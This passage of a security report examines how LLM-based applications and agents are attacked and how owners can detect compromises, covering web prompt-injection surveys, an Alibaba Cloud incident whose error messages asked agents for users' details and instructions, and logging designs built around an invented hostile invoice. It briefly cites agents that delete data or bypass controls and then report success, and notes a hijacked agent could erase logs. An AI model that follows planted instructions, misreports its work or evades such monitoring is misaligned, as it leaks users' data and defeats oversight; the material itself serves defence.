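Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with only 5% of organisations running agents in production. The two surveys asked different questions, so a company that is extending an agent from one team to several could call this "scaling" in McKinsey's survey and "limited production" in Cisco's. A defender can't learn from either figure how many agents a company runs or which systems they can change.

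The research firm Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents by the end of 2026. McKinsey's 40% doesn't confirm this, because it is a share of large organisations rather than of software products. A company could scale one agent while almost none of its other programs contained any, and a software maker could add an agent that most customers never switch on. Testing the forecast would require listing the products in use and checking each one for agents.

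### How fast are the targets growing?

| Group and measure | Earlier share | Later share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 | About 1.6 times |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 | About 1.35 times |
| EU firms with ten or more staff using AI | 13.5%, 2024 | 19.95%, 2025 | About 1.5 times |
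| Bulgarian firms with ten or more staff using AI | 6.47%, 2024 | 8.55%, 2025 | About 1.3 times |
| British firms using AI, executives' answers | 61%, early 2025 | 71%, January 2026 | About 1.2 times |
| Organisations above 1 billion dollars in revenue scaling agents | 27%, mid-2025 | 40%, May–June 2026 | About 1.6 times |
| Smaller organisations scaling agents | 22%, mid-2025 | 22%, May–June 2026 | No growth |

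Most of the growth rates are between 1.2 and 1.6 times a year. The series for large organisations scaling agents is the closest to a count of targets. It grew faster than the current Census series but is less reliable, because it comes from a consultancy's online survey.

All of these rates could understate the growth in targets because none of the series in the table measures the average number of applications per firm. The total in operation is that average multiplied by the number of firms running applications. If the number of firms grows by a factor of 1.35 in a year and the average grows by a factor of 1.5, the total roughly doubles. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations using AI in three or more business functions rose from 51% to 56%. This suggests that AI is spreading moderately within companies, but the number of assistants within each function can vary widely.

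Adoption by firms can also rise without creating many targets, if most new users only open a chatbot in a browser. If the attack count grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would roughly match the growth in firms using AI, but attacks per application could still be rising or falling.

Counts of software activity come closer to measuring the number of applications, but they can rise without any new applications. Automated builds download the same package many times, as in the LiteLLM case, and an application sends more model requests as its workload grows. If the wholesaler received twice as many invoices, its assistant would send about twice as many requests, but an attacker would still have one application to target.

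Companies are also writing more of their own software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. Not all of these replacements contain an LLM, but when one does, the company has to find and fix its flaws itself because no outside supplier maintains it.

### What the applications can reach

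The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can read and change. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey distributed by the security vendor Netskope, measured where agents have write access (permission to change or send things).

| System | Share reporting that agents can write to it |
|---|---|
| Collaboration tools | 53% |
| Email | 40% |
| Code repositories | 25% |
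| Identity providers | 8% |

An attacker can use write access to email to send out stolen data, as in the hostile-invoice example. Identity providers, which control who can log in to a company's other services, have the lowest share, but their misuse could cause the most harm. An agent with enough rights there could create an account for an attacker, who would then no longer need the agent.

These figures leave out read-only agents, which can still expose data through their answers, as EchoLeak showed. The share of companies whose data could be stolen through an agent is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Netskope sells products that control this kind of access, so a survey by an independent body would be more convincing.

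Where companies use agents also affects what an attacker could reach. In McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing. IT agents may hold administrator rights, and knowledge management agents need access to many internal documents. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes assistants connected to support tickets, source code, chat and cloud dashboards. Some of these assistants can query internal databases and start automated workflows with little human involvement.

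### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. Anyone on the internet can reach an Ollama server if its owner opens it to outside connections and doesn't require a login. Researchers can count these servers, which are one part of the LLM stack, by sending requests to large numbers of internet addresses and recording which ones answer.

The exposed servers became more attractive to attackers in May 2026, when Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* disclosed a flaw that let outsiders copy parts of an unpatched server's memory without logging in. That memory could contain users' prompts, system prompts and API keys. Cyera, which sells data-security products, said about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed. SentinelLABS, the research arm of another security vendor, had counted 175,108 in *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company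 Censys.

SentinelLABS's number is a running total over 293 days, and 36% of the servers appeared only once in that time. A laptop exposed by mistake for an afternoon would count as much as a company server that stayed open the whole time. If the scan identified servers by internet address, a home computer whose address changed could also count several times.

Far fewer servers were exposed at any one time. The researchers recorded 7.23 million sightings over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. The most persistent 13% of servers accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings, or about 240 each. This suggests that the scan usually detected a server no more than once a day, so roughly 25,000 servers may have been reachable on a typical day.

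A separate scan supports that estimate. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports that a researcher found about 25,000 open Ollama servers worldwide in April 2026. Cyera's figure of 300,000 came a month later and was twelve times as high, a difference that growth can hardly explain. Cyera describes the servers as "currently exposed", but its advisory gives neither a counting method nor a scan date, so its figure should carry the least weight of the three.

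The same article's calculation that exposure grew 22-fold in seven months is almost certainly wrong. Its starting point is the 1,139 servers that Cisco's Talos research group found in September 2025. SentinelLABS's scan overlapped with that period and recorded many thousands of sightings a day, so Talos had probably searched less widely, and growth can only be measured by comparing scans that look for the same thing in the same way.

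Vectra AI lists more counts with the same problem. One firm reported more than 230,000 reachable servers running Ray, which spreads work across machines, in November 2025. In November 2024, Trend Micro had found 80 exposed servers for llama.cpp, which runs models, and 57 of them appeared to have no login. Vectra AI says that none of the scans it cites has a stated method, which is too harsh on SentinelLABS, because it published the length of its scan, the number of sightings and how often individual servers appeared.

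An exposed model server also may not be a company's LLM-based application. Depending on how SentinelLABS grouped the networks, 32% to 56% of the servers were on telecom networks that include home connections. Many of these servers may belong to hobbyists. Thieves can still run models on them at the owner's expense, but there may be no customer records or company email to steal.

More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which means they could support an agent. SentinelLABS considers this a sign that owners have connected the servers to other software, but the figure doesn't show that, because a model can support tool calling without being connected to any tools. About 5,000 servers combined advanced capabilities with an average uptime of 87%, and these are the most likely to do regular work for someone.

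Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, while SentinelLABS says it accepts them only from the same computer until the owner changes a setting. Either way, a company can protect itself by scanning its own internet addresses for Ollama and putting any server it finds behind a login and a firewall.

### Do companies feel prepared?

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, reports in *State of AI Security 2026* that 83% of organisations it surveyed planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. The introduction dates these results to the start of 2025 but does not describe the survey.

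The probable source is Cisco's AI Readiness Index. In its press release for that study, Cisco (2025) gives the same 83% and describes a double-blind survey of 8,000 senior IT and business leaders in charge of AI strategy at organisations with more than 500 employees, across 26 industries. But Cisco reports that 31% were fully equipped to control and secure agents, and uses 29% for a different measure, the share of organisations that had integrated AI into their security and identity systems. The exact origin of the readiness figure is therefore uncertain, though both numbers suggest that about three in ten felt prepared.

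These are opinions about readiness, and a confident company may not have looked for problems. In Cisco's index, only 42% said they were highly aware of threats specific to AI. The results also don't represent firms like the wholesaler, which might have fewer than 500 employees and nobody in charge of AI strategy. In Goldman Sachs's survey of smaller businesses, about 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

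Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco questioned 3,472 technology leaders in a newer survey in March and April 2026. Of these, 71% expected AI threats to develop faster than their existing security controls, and nearly 70% saw a growing number of blind spots on their networks. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether readiness has improved or worsened.

Questions about specific controls are more useful than questions about confidence. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 23% said they enforced AI security as an action takes place, 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees following them, and 11% had nothing in place. At 91% of organisations, staff discovered what an agent had done only afterwards. For the wholesaler, that could be soon enough to stop a payment but too late to stop a reply containing another supplier's prices.

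## Are attacks rising with adoption?

As the number of applications grows, compromises can become more common even while each application becomes safer. A simple model separates the two effects. The number of compromises to expect in a year is:

compromises = applications × attempts per application × success rate

The adoption surveys only help estimate the number of applications. The number of attempts depends on the attackers, and the success rate depends on the models and how owners set up their applications.

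If 1,000 applications each face 20 attempts a year and 0.5% of attempts succeed, there are 20,000 attempts and 100 compromises a year. These and the other numbers in the table are invented. In the table, the number of applications grows by half and better models halve the success rate.

| Invented scenario | Applications | Attempts per application | Success rate | Compromises | Compromises per 100 applications |
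|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 100 | 10 |
| Attempts unchanged | 1,500 | 20 | 0.25% | 75 | 5 |
| Attempts double | 1,500 | 40 | 0.25% | 150 | 10 |
| Attempts triple | 1,500 | 60 | 0.25% | 225 | 15 |

If attempts double, an insurer covering all the applications pays for 150 compromises instead of 100, but the risk to any one application stays the same. That risk rises only if attempts more than double.

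The model uses averages, which can mislead when attackers choose their targets. Suppose that in the starting year, 0.9% of attempts succeed against half the applications and 0.1% succeed against the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but attackers who aim all 20,000 attempts at the weaker half achieve 180 compromises. The model also fits supply-chain attacks badly because one poisoned release can reach thousands of applications at once, so a year with few compromises is weak evidence that the next will have few.

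Public records contain only the compromises that somebody noticed and published, so the recorded number can rise even when the number of attacks doesn't. For example, if victims report 10 of 100 compromises, better monitoring could raise the recorded number to 20.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Prompt injection attempts are easiest to count when they are instructions on public web pages. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a free archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

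The genuine injections included guidance on how to summarise a page and pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some promoted a business in AI search results. Others were meant to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged the deletion attempts unlikely to work and found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

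Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year (1.32⁴ is about 3.0), while most measures of adoption grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

That comparison is weak because Google published no counts behind the percentage. A 32% rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. One website operator who copied an instruction onto a few hundred pages could also have caused much of the increase. It is unclear, too, what counts as "malicious". Google applies the word to data theft and destruction, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also applies it to search manipulation and the blocking of agents.

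The security vendor Forcepoint published findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security, they included a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought the use of the same templates on several sites suggested organised tooling.

### How common are they?

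*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the counts that Google's post lacks. It covers about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections produced 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 remained after a review that combined automatic grouping with manual checks. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

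The researchers also searched for injection phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Because these searches specifically targeted injections, only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
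| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Requests for random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Bans on copying personal information or training on the page |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | A request to include a telltale phrase in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | An order to drop the current task |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Demands for praise, citations or good reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | Requests for system prompts or secrets |

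Some injections serve several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the injections are aimed at programs that copy web pages in bulk. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and under 2% were in visitors' comments. Besides the 13 attempts at theft, 157 injections in the first group were meant to make a model run commands, such as one to delete a database. Theft and commands together make up about 1% of the collection.

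Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common one, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Since people evidently copy pranks and no-scraping notices from one another, shared wording is weaker evidence of organised crime than Forcepoint suggests.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive and found that 5,672 of them already contained an injection in October 2024. The number of pages with injections therefore grew over the following year by a factor of at most 1.7, or about 1.5 if the pages missing from the archive resembled the others. Actual growth was probably slower, because the researchers could not count pages that had lost their injections before October 2025.

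The same calculation for the three months before October 2025 gives growth of at most 13%. This is compatible with Google's 32%, which covers a later period and counts only malicious injections. But there is no sign here that planted instructions as a whole were spreading much faster than the applications that might read them.

### Do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work. They took 100 different injections and the pages containing them, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They counted a trial as successful if the model followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

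The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when models received the page as plain text, which loses its colours, layout and code. It was 1.1% when they received the page's code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. The small models did worst, following an average of 8% of injections in plain text. Closed commercial models followed 0.6% across all formats.

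Some injections failed because of errors rather than a successful defence. About a quarter of the trials with complete server responses ended in errors, mostly because the text was too long for the model. In six trials, the model's output included a warning about the injection but still followed its instructions.

If 8 in every million web pages contain an injection, a rough estimate is that an assistant reading 10,000 random pages a day as plain text would encounter about 29 injections a year and follow about one. Only about 1% of injections try to obtain data or run commands, so decades would pass, on average, before the assistant followed a harmful one. Real assistants don't choose pages at random, and the study found higher rates on some job and shopping sites. Even so, web injections aimed at any AI system that reads the page are currently a small danger to most applications.

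The trials measured only what models wrote, so they can't show what happens when an agent with tools reads such a page. A model that prints random numbers spoils the summary, but this doesn't give anyone access to data.

### What the scans miss

Both scans search for recognisable phrases, so they are best at finding clumsy attacks. The EchoLeak email looked like ordinary business text and the pallet supplier's hidden paragraph reads like a processing note, so a list of phrases about ignoring previous instructions would probably miss both. Google's finding of low sophistication may therefore partly reflect its method. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their search can also miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised or inside images.

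Where a study looks for attacks affects what it finds as much as its method does. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and it contains no private mail, invoices, support tickets or internal documents. A website can also show one page to the crawler and another to an AI agent. An attacker who wants one company's contracts has no reason to post the attack publicly.

The scans also don't show how often agents read the hostile pages. If agents visit twice as many pages, they encounter twice as many injections, even if nobody writes a new one. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that traffic from AI crawlers is growing 21% a month, which would multiply it almost tenfold in a year. Many crawlers only collect pages for search or training, so this figure doesn't measure growth in attacks on companies'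 applications. But it does show that attempts per application could rise quickly while the number of hostile pages stays the same.

### OWASP's vote and its incident record

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM-based applications used to rest on expert opinion alone. For the 2026 edition, published in August, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail for the project's software to classify them. A vote by practitioners counts for three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data counts for one quarter.

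| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Exposure of hidden context | 7 | 8 |
| Weaknesses in retrieval stores | 8 | 9 |
| Improper handling of output | 5 | 10 |

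"Excessive agency" means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. The invoice assistant's permission to search every contract is an example. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by another vendor, reports that the rankings from the practitioner vote and the incident record clearly matched on this risk. The rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record.

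Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On that explanation, the model would have a high rate of attempts and a low rate of success.

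A low incident count can't by itself show that the defences are working, although Invicti says it does. The count would also be low if few attackers tried, or if victims didn't recognise what had happened. A high count would have been just as good a reason to rank the risk first.

Some evidence does favour OWASP. Attack success rates in the model makers' own tests have fallen sharply, and large companies spend money on filters and restrictions. But defences are uneven, and nearly a third of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's browser test when safeguards were absent. Many companies run weaker models with little protection, and if attackers were trying often, those companies should regularly be compromised. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, also says that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, according to ReversingLabs. If he is right, any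 successful defence must come mainly from the software around the model.

The web scans support the simpler explanation that serious attacks are rare, at least on public pages. They found thirteen attempts at data theft across 1.2 billion addresses and two targeted searches, too few to suggest an established criminal business. Criminals have easier options, such as stolen keys, and many applications have only recently gained the tools that make them worth hijacking.

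Attacks through mail and documents could be going unnoticed. The clerk in the earlier example saw nothing wrong with the hostile invoice. A supplier who learned its competitors' prices would keep quiet, and the wholesaler might blame bad luck for a lost negotiation.

The choice of databases probably matters too. OWASP (2026) calls its material "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but a vulnerability database records flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, although Microsoft said no customer was affected. If a hostile invoice exposed the wholesaler's price list, the vulnerability database would have no entry, because no product had a flaw that a patch could fix. The harm database, by contrast, can include chatbot mistakes that involved no attacker, which may help explain why misinformation scores so high.

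OWASP's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and it can't be the only one. Rarity seems the better explanation for public web pages. For mail and internal documents, the record doesn't show whether attacks are rare or unnoticed. A better test would compare well-defended and poorly defended applications that receive the same kind of mail, and count both blocked and successful attempts.

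### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

An incident in December 2026 shows how an injection can reach an agent without appearing in any web scan. A developer in China was using an AI agent to manage his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, many of his requests began to fail. Some error messages contained several thousand characters of English text addressed to the agent.

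The text asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of his code repository and the name of the model. It also asked for the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools. His requests did not require this information, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

The developer then checked whether somebody had tampered with his computer or his connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program and got the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's identifier. He ran these tests on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

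On 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent the messages. It said that frequent requests from the agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it wanted the details only for security purposes. It promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. It did not explain why a single request had triggered the message in the developer's test.

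Nothing published so far shows that any agent sent the data, so this appears to have been an attempt rather than a compromise. The sender, Alibaba Cloud, was not a criminal, and its stated aim resembles that of website operators who plant instructions to identify bots, although it asked for far more. Including such cases in a count of attempts changes the total considerably, because protecting data and identifying bots are two of the most common purposes of instructions planted on the web.

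The case also supports the suspicion that injections go unrecognised. The developer investigated because his requests had stopped working. If the service had returned the normal answer with the same text below it, he might never have read that text. A search of Common Crawl could not have found the message either, because it existed only in replies to one customer's requests. The message came from a supplier that the agent had good reason to contact, so a rule allowing text from approved services would have let it through.

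### What the breach reports count

The large annual reports on data breaches mostly sort intrusions by how the attacker got in. In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 48% involved a third party. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of cases and through voice phishing in 11%.

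Neither set of categories isolates LLM-based applications. A break-in through Langflow, which has more entries in CISA's catalogue than any other LLM product, would count as a software flaw, and the Drift thefts would count as a third-party breach. Verizon's announcement reports that employee use of AI at work rose from 15% to 45% in a year, but it describes that figure once as unapproved use and once as frequent use of any AI tool. Neither description makes it a measure of compromised applications.

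IBM's annual survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach, conducted by the research firm Ponemon Institute, includes questions about AI systems. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 such organisations had experienced a breach of AI models or applications between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20% of 602 organisations in the following twelve months, and the law firm Alston & Bird gives it as 21%. IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", but that figure measures attackers' use of AI as a tool rather than attacks on AI systems.

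Every organisation in the survey had already been breached, so the 21% is not the share of all companies with a compromised application. The sample also leaves out very small and very large incidents. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, so the theft of a few hundred supplier contracts from the wholesaler would probably be too small to be included.

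The increase from 13% to 21% is a factor of 1.6. Even if Ponemon had chosen the organisations at random, samples of this size would leave the true factor anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.1. Some of the increase could also come from organisations getting better at recognising attacks. In the earlier survey, a further 8% did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI systems, which would bring the 13% to 21% if all of them had been compromised. Better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but if even a few of those organisations had been compromised and similar ones could tell a year later, the real increase would be smaller.

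The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services (27% each). Joos (2026) reports in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open or a proprietary model. Both findings fit the view that access matters more than the choice of model. The survey also includes prompt injection, which Alston & Bird list among the costliest AI-related breaches. Some victims therefore report such attacks, even though public databases contain few.

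The 92% in Joos's title is high partly because most companies lack these controls anyway. Security Management reports that only 40% of the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. If both questions meant the same thing, about 32% of organisations without controls reported an AI breach, and about 4% of those with them did. The true difference is probably smaller, since a company that has just been breached is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

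IBM's figures would rise with adoption even if the risk to each company using AI stayed constant, because more of the breached companies would have an AI application to attack. The American and European surveys of firms and McKinsey's survey of large organisations suggest that adoption grew by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.6 a year. IBM's factor of 1.6 is at the top of that range, so the risk to each company using AI may hardly have changed. Given the sampling error in IBM's figures, that risk could have fallen by about a fifth or risen by more than half. Many companies also added applications during the year, so the risk per application has probably grown more slowly than the risk per company, and may have fallen.

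## What records does a compromised application leave?

Companies can report only the compromises they notice, and noticing them depends on telemetry, the records that an application and the systems around it produce while running. Conventional logs record which account did what, when, and whether it had permission. When the hostile invoice caused the assistant to send competitors' prices to a supplier, the mail system logged an approved application sending a message with a valid token, and the contract store logged a permitted search. Both entries are accurate, but neither records why the assistant acted.

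An attacker who uses stolen tokens leaves equally ordinary log entries, as Cloudflare learned in the Drift thefts. Other attacks are easier to see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a hijacked agent that downloads malware, which ordinary security software may catch. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a server such as Langflow may also start an unfamiliar program on it.

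An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then sometimes "report that everything with the task went fine". IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* relays a suggestion to have agents, or the software that coordinates them, write their outputs to a text file at each stage of a task. The coordinating software is the better choice, because a hijacked agent could leave things out of its file. The software should write to a store that the agent's access tokens don't let it modify, since an agent with enough rights can delete logs.

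### Which records matter

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The exact text the model received and returned | What the tools then did |
| Identifiers of retrieved documents | Which outside text and which private documents shared a context window | Whether the model acted on the outside text |
| Tool calls with their arguments | Which contracts the assistant searched for, or which account number it entered | Anything a tool server does beyond the request |
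| Identity and permission decisions | Which token made a request and which rule allowed it | Whether a thief is using the token |
| Package and model versions | Whether a poisoned release was running at a given time | What that release did |
| Outgoing network traffic | Connections to unfamiliar addresses | Data that leave through an approved channel |
| Token spending | How much text the models processed, and at whose expense | A theft that needs only one more request |

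The tokens in the last row are the pieces of text for which a provider bills, not access tokens. Lawyer Andrew Tannenbaum told IT Brew that security tools already watch for unexpectedly heavy computing use by agents. Such monitoring can reveal a stolen model key or an agent stuck in a loop, but the hostile invoice added only one model request. If the assistant handles 100 invoices a day, it would make 401 requests that day instead of 400.

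A log of tool names without arguments would miss the impostor's changed bank account number.

### The invoice assistant's log

This invented log combines entries from four systems for the hostile invoice.

| Time | System | Entry | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Mail | Message 318 arrives from supplier 44 | None yet |
| 09:14:03 | Application | Task starts; message 318 enters the context window | T52 |
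| 09:14:05 | Application | Model request 1 returns a tool call: search contracts, supplier 44 | T52 |
| 09:14:05 | Contract store | Search allowed; returns contract 44 | T52 |
| 09:14:07 | Application | Model request 2 returns a tool call: search contracts, product "pallets" | T52 |
| 09:14:07 | Contract store | Search allowed; returns contracts 12, 31, 44 and 58 | T52 |
| 09:14:10 | Application | Model request 3 returns a tool call: draft payment, 1,400 euros, account from contract 44 | T52 |
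| 09:14:10 | Accounting | Assistant creates draft 880 | T52 |
| 09:14:13 | Application | Model request 4 returns a tool call: send reply to supplier 44 | T52 |
| 09:14:13 | Mail | Message 319 leaves for supplier 44 | T52 |
| 09:14:15 | Application | Model request 5 ends the task | T52 |
| 11:30:40 | Accounting | Clerk releases draft 880 | T52 |

To see the theft, an investigator has to link the arrival of message 318, the second contract search and the sending of message 319. Together they show that mail arrived from supplier 44, and that the assistant then opened three other suppliers' contracts and wrote back to supplier 44. The text of message 319 would confirm that prices left the company.

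The identifier in the last column makes this link possible. The application's code creates a new one when a task starts and attaches it to every model request and tool call, and each connected system copies it into its own log. Without it, an investigator would have to match entries by time. That fails when the assistant handles ten invoices in the same minute, because the contract store's log then contains ten searches made with the same token.

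The code has to attach the identifier itself, because planted text could get a model to change it. Some systems have no field for another program's identifier, so the application can instead save that system's reference, such as the number of the outgoing message, next to its own identifier.

When an application has a memory, a note written during one task can influence another task months later, and the two tasks are logged under different identifiers. Each note therefore needs to include the identifier of the task that created it, so that the records can be linked.

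Even a complete chain shows only the order of events. The model might have made the second search by mistake, regardless of the white paragraph. An investigator can test this by running the same model version on the stored context window, using dummy tools, with and without the paragraph. Models can give different answers to identical input, so each condition needs perhaps 20 runs. If the second search appears in most runs with the paragraph and in none without it, the paragraph almost certainly caused it. This test requires the full text of the prompt, which many companies prefer not to keep.

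### Which records reveal each way in

| Way in | Example | Records that would reveal it | Records that look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Hostile invoice | The incoming message, contract searches and reply, linked by task | Permission decisions and the payment draft |
| Content | Instruction saved in memory | Writes to memory, with the source of each note | The later request, which may contain no outside text except the note |
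| Software and suppliers | Poisoned LiteLLM release | Package versions with installation times; outgoing traffic | Prompts, answers and tool calls |
| Software and suppliers | Tool server that copies outgoing mail | The mail service's list of recipients, compared with the tool call | The tool call and its result |
| Software and suppliers | Flaw in a gateway or inference server | Incoming web requests, new programs on the server, outgoing traffic | Tool calls, unless the intruder forges them |
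| Stolen credentials | Mailbox token | Requests in the mail system that belong to no task | The application's own log |
| Stolen credentials | Model API key | The provider's bill, compared with the gateway's count | The gateway's log, if the thief contacts the provider directly |
| Stolen credentials | Transcripts copied at the provider | Use of a planted secret | Everything else the customer records |

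Several of these attacks become visible only when someone compares records from two systems. If the contract store logs 412 searches in a day with the assistant's token but the application logs only 400 search calls, the other 12 came from somewhere else. A missing task identifier would reveal them, but a thief who had seen an old identifier could reuse it, so comparing the counts is also useful.

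Comparing tool calls with the mail service's records would have exposed postmark-mcp in the same way. This works only if the second record comes from a system the attacker doesn't control.

The records also have to still exist after the machine is deleted. In an attack like the one on LiteLLM, a company that deletes its build machines after each run might lose the evidence within minutes unless it has copied the logs elsewhere.

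### A proposal for monitoring the whole application

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that application owners should expect some attacks to succeed and keep enough records to investigate them. They base this approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously monitors a company's computers and follows set procedures when it finds an intrusion.

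An application's work can be divided into eight stages. A user sends a prompt, the application looks up its tools, and it sends a combined prompt to the model, which may draw on retrieved documents or memory. The model returns a plan, the application runs the tools and assembles a final prompt, the model answers, and the application delivers the answer. The middle stages can repeat many times.

The proposal covers 14 categories of threat:

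- prompt injection
- adversarial inputs, such as text with invisible characters
- gradual manipulation of answers over several steps
- overload and endless loops
- poisoning of live data
- poisoning of a live model
- leaks of sensitive data
- leaks between customers or sessions
- leaks of training data
- theft of the model
- removal of watermarks
- drift in the model's behaviour
- misinformation
- misuse of the application

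The categories contain 43 routes of attack, and for each one the researchers list records that would help reveal it. For injections through retrieved documents, the application would log each document's identifier, its rank in the search results, its source and age, and a hash of its text. A hash is a short value calculated from the text that changes if the text does, so it reveals later tampering.

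The application would check that each field in a tool result has the expected type and length. A sentence in a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" is suspicious. This check would work well for the wholesaler's contract store, where a price should be a number, but would do little for an invoice, which can contain any text.

Zhang and colleagues also propose logging every change to an application's memory and tagging each answer with the notes it used. To detect leaks between customers, they suggest putting a canary token in one customer's context window and searching other customers' answers for it.

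The researchers admit that nobody has a complete collection of suspicious patterns, and that a legitimate complex instruction can look exactly like an attack. Loosening detection to avoid blocking legitimate work therefore lets attacks through. The next section covers how well programs can score such text.

The researchers also acknowledge that checking free text often requires another language model, which slows every answer. They propose running quick fixed checks on everything and using a model only for risky or unclear cases. Outsiders can't see enough of a system built on a closed commercial model to audit it properly, so they ask cloud providers to offer controlled access to the necessary records.

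The paper is a position paper and reports no prototype or test of the design, so it gives no detection rate, false positive rate or running cost. Its numerical thresholds are examples. One flags any request that uses more than 100,000 tokens, which could suit an invoice assistant but trigger constantly for an agent that writes software.

Zhang and colleagues also exclude flaws rooted in ordinary software, so their 14 categories don't cover the break-ins through Langflow. Some of the records they want, such as a graphics processor's memory allocations, are available only to whoever runs the model. The wholesaler could ignore those, along with the records for watermarks and model theft, and begin with records of documents, memory, tool calls and permissions.

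Their case for monitoring is stronger than their evidence for this particular design. They argue that testing before release finds only the attacks that testers thought of, and that filters check single inputs, outputs or short sequences rather than the whole process. The hostile invoice supports this, because the theft is visible only when the whole task is examined.

### Logs on rented platforms

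A company that writes its own application can decide what to log, but one that uses a finished assistant depends on what the supplier records and shares. To investigate an attack like EchoLeak, a customer would need the identifier of the email that the assistant retrieved, the full answer including the image's web address, and the browser's request for that image. The identifier and the answer exist in the supplier's systems. The request may be in the customer's own network log, although that log might show only the server's name.

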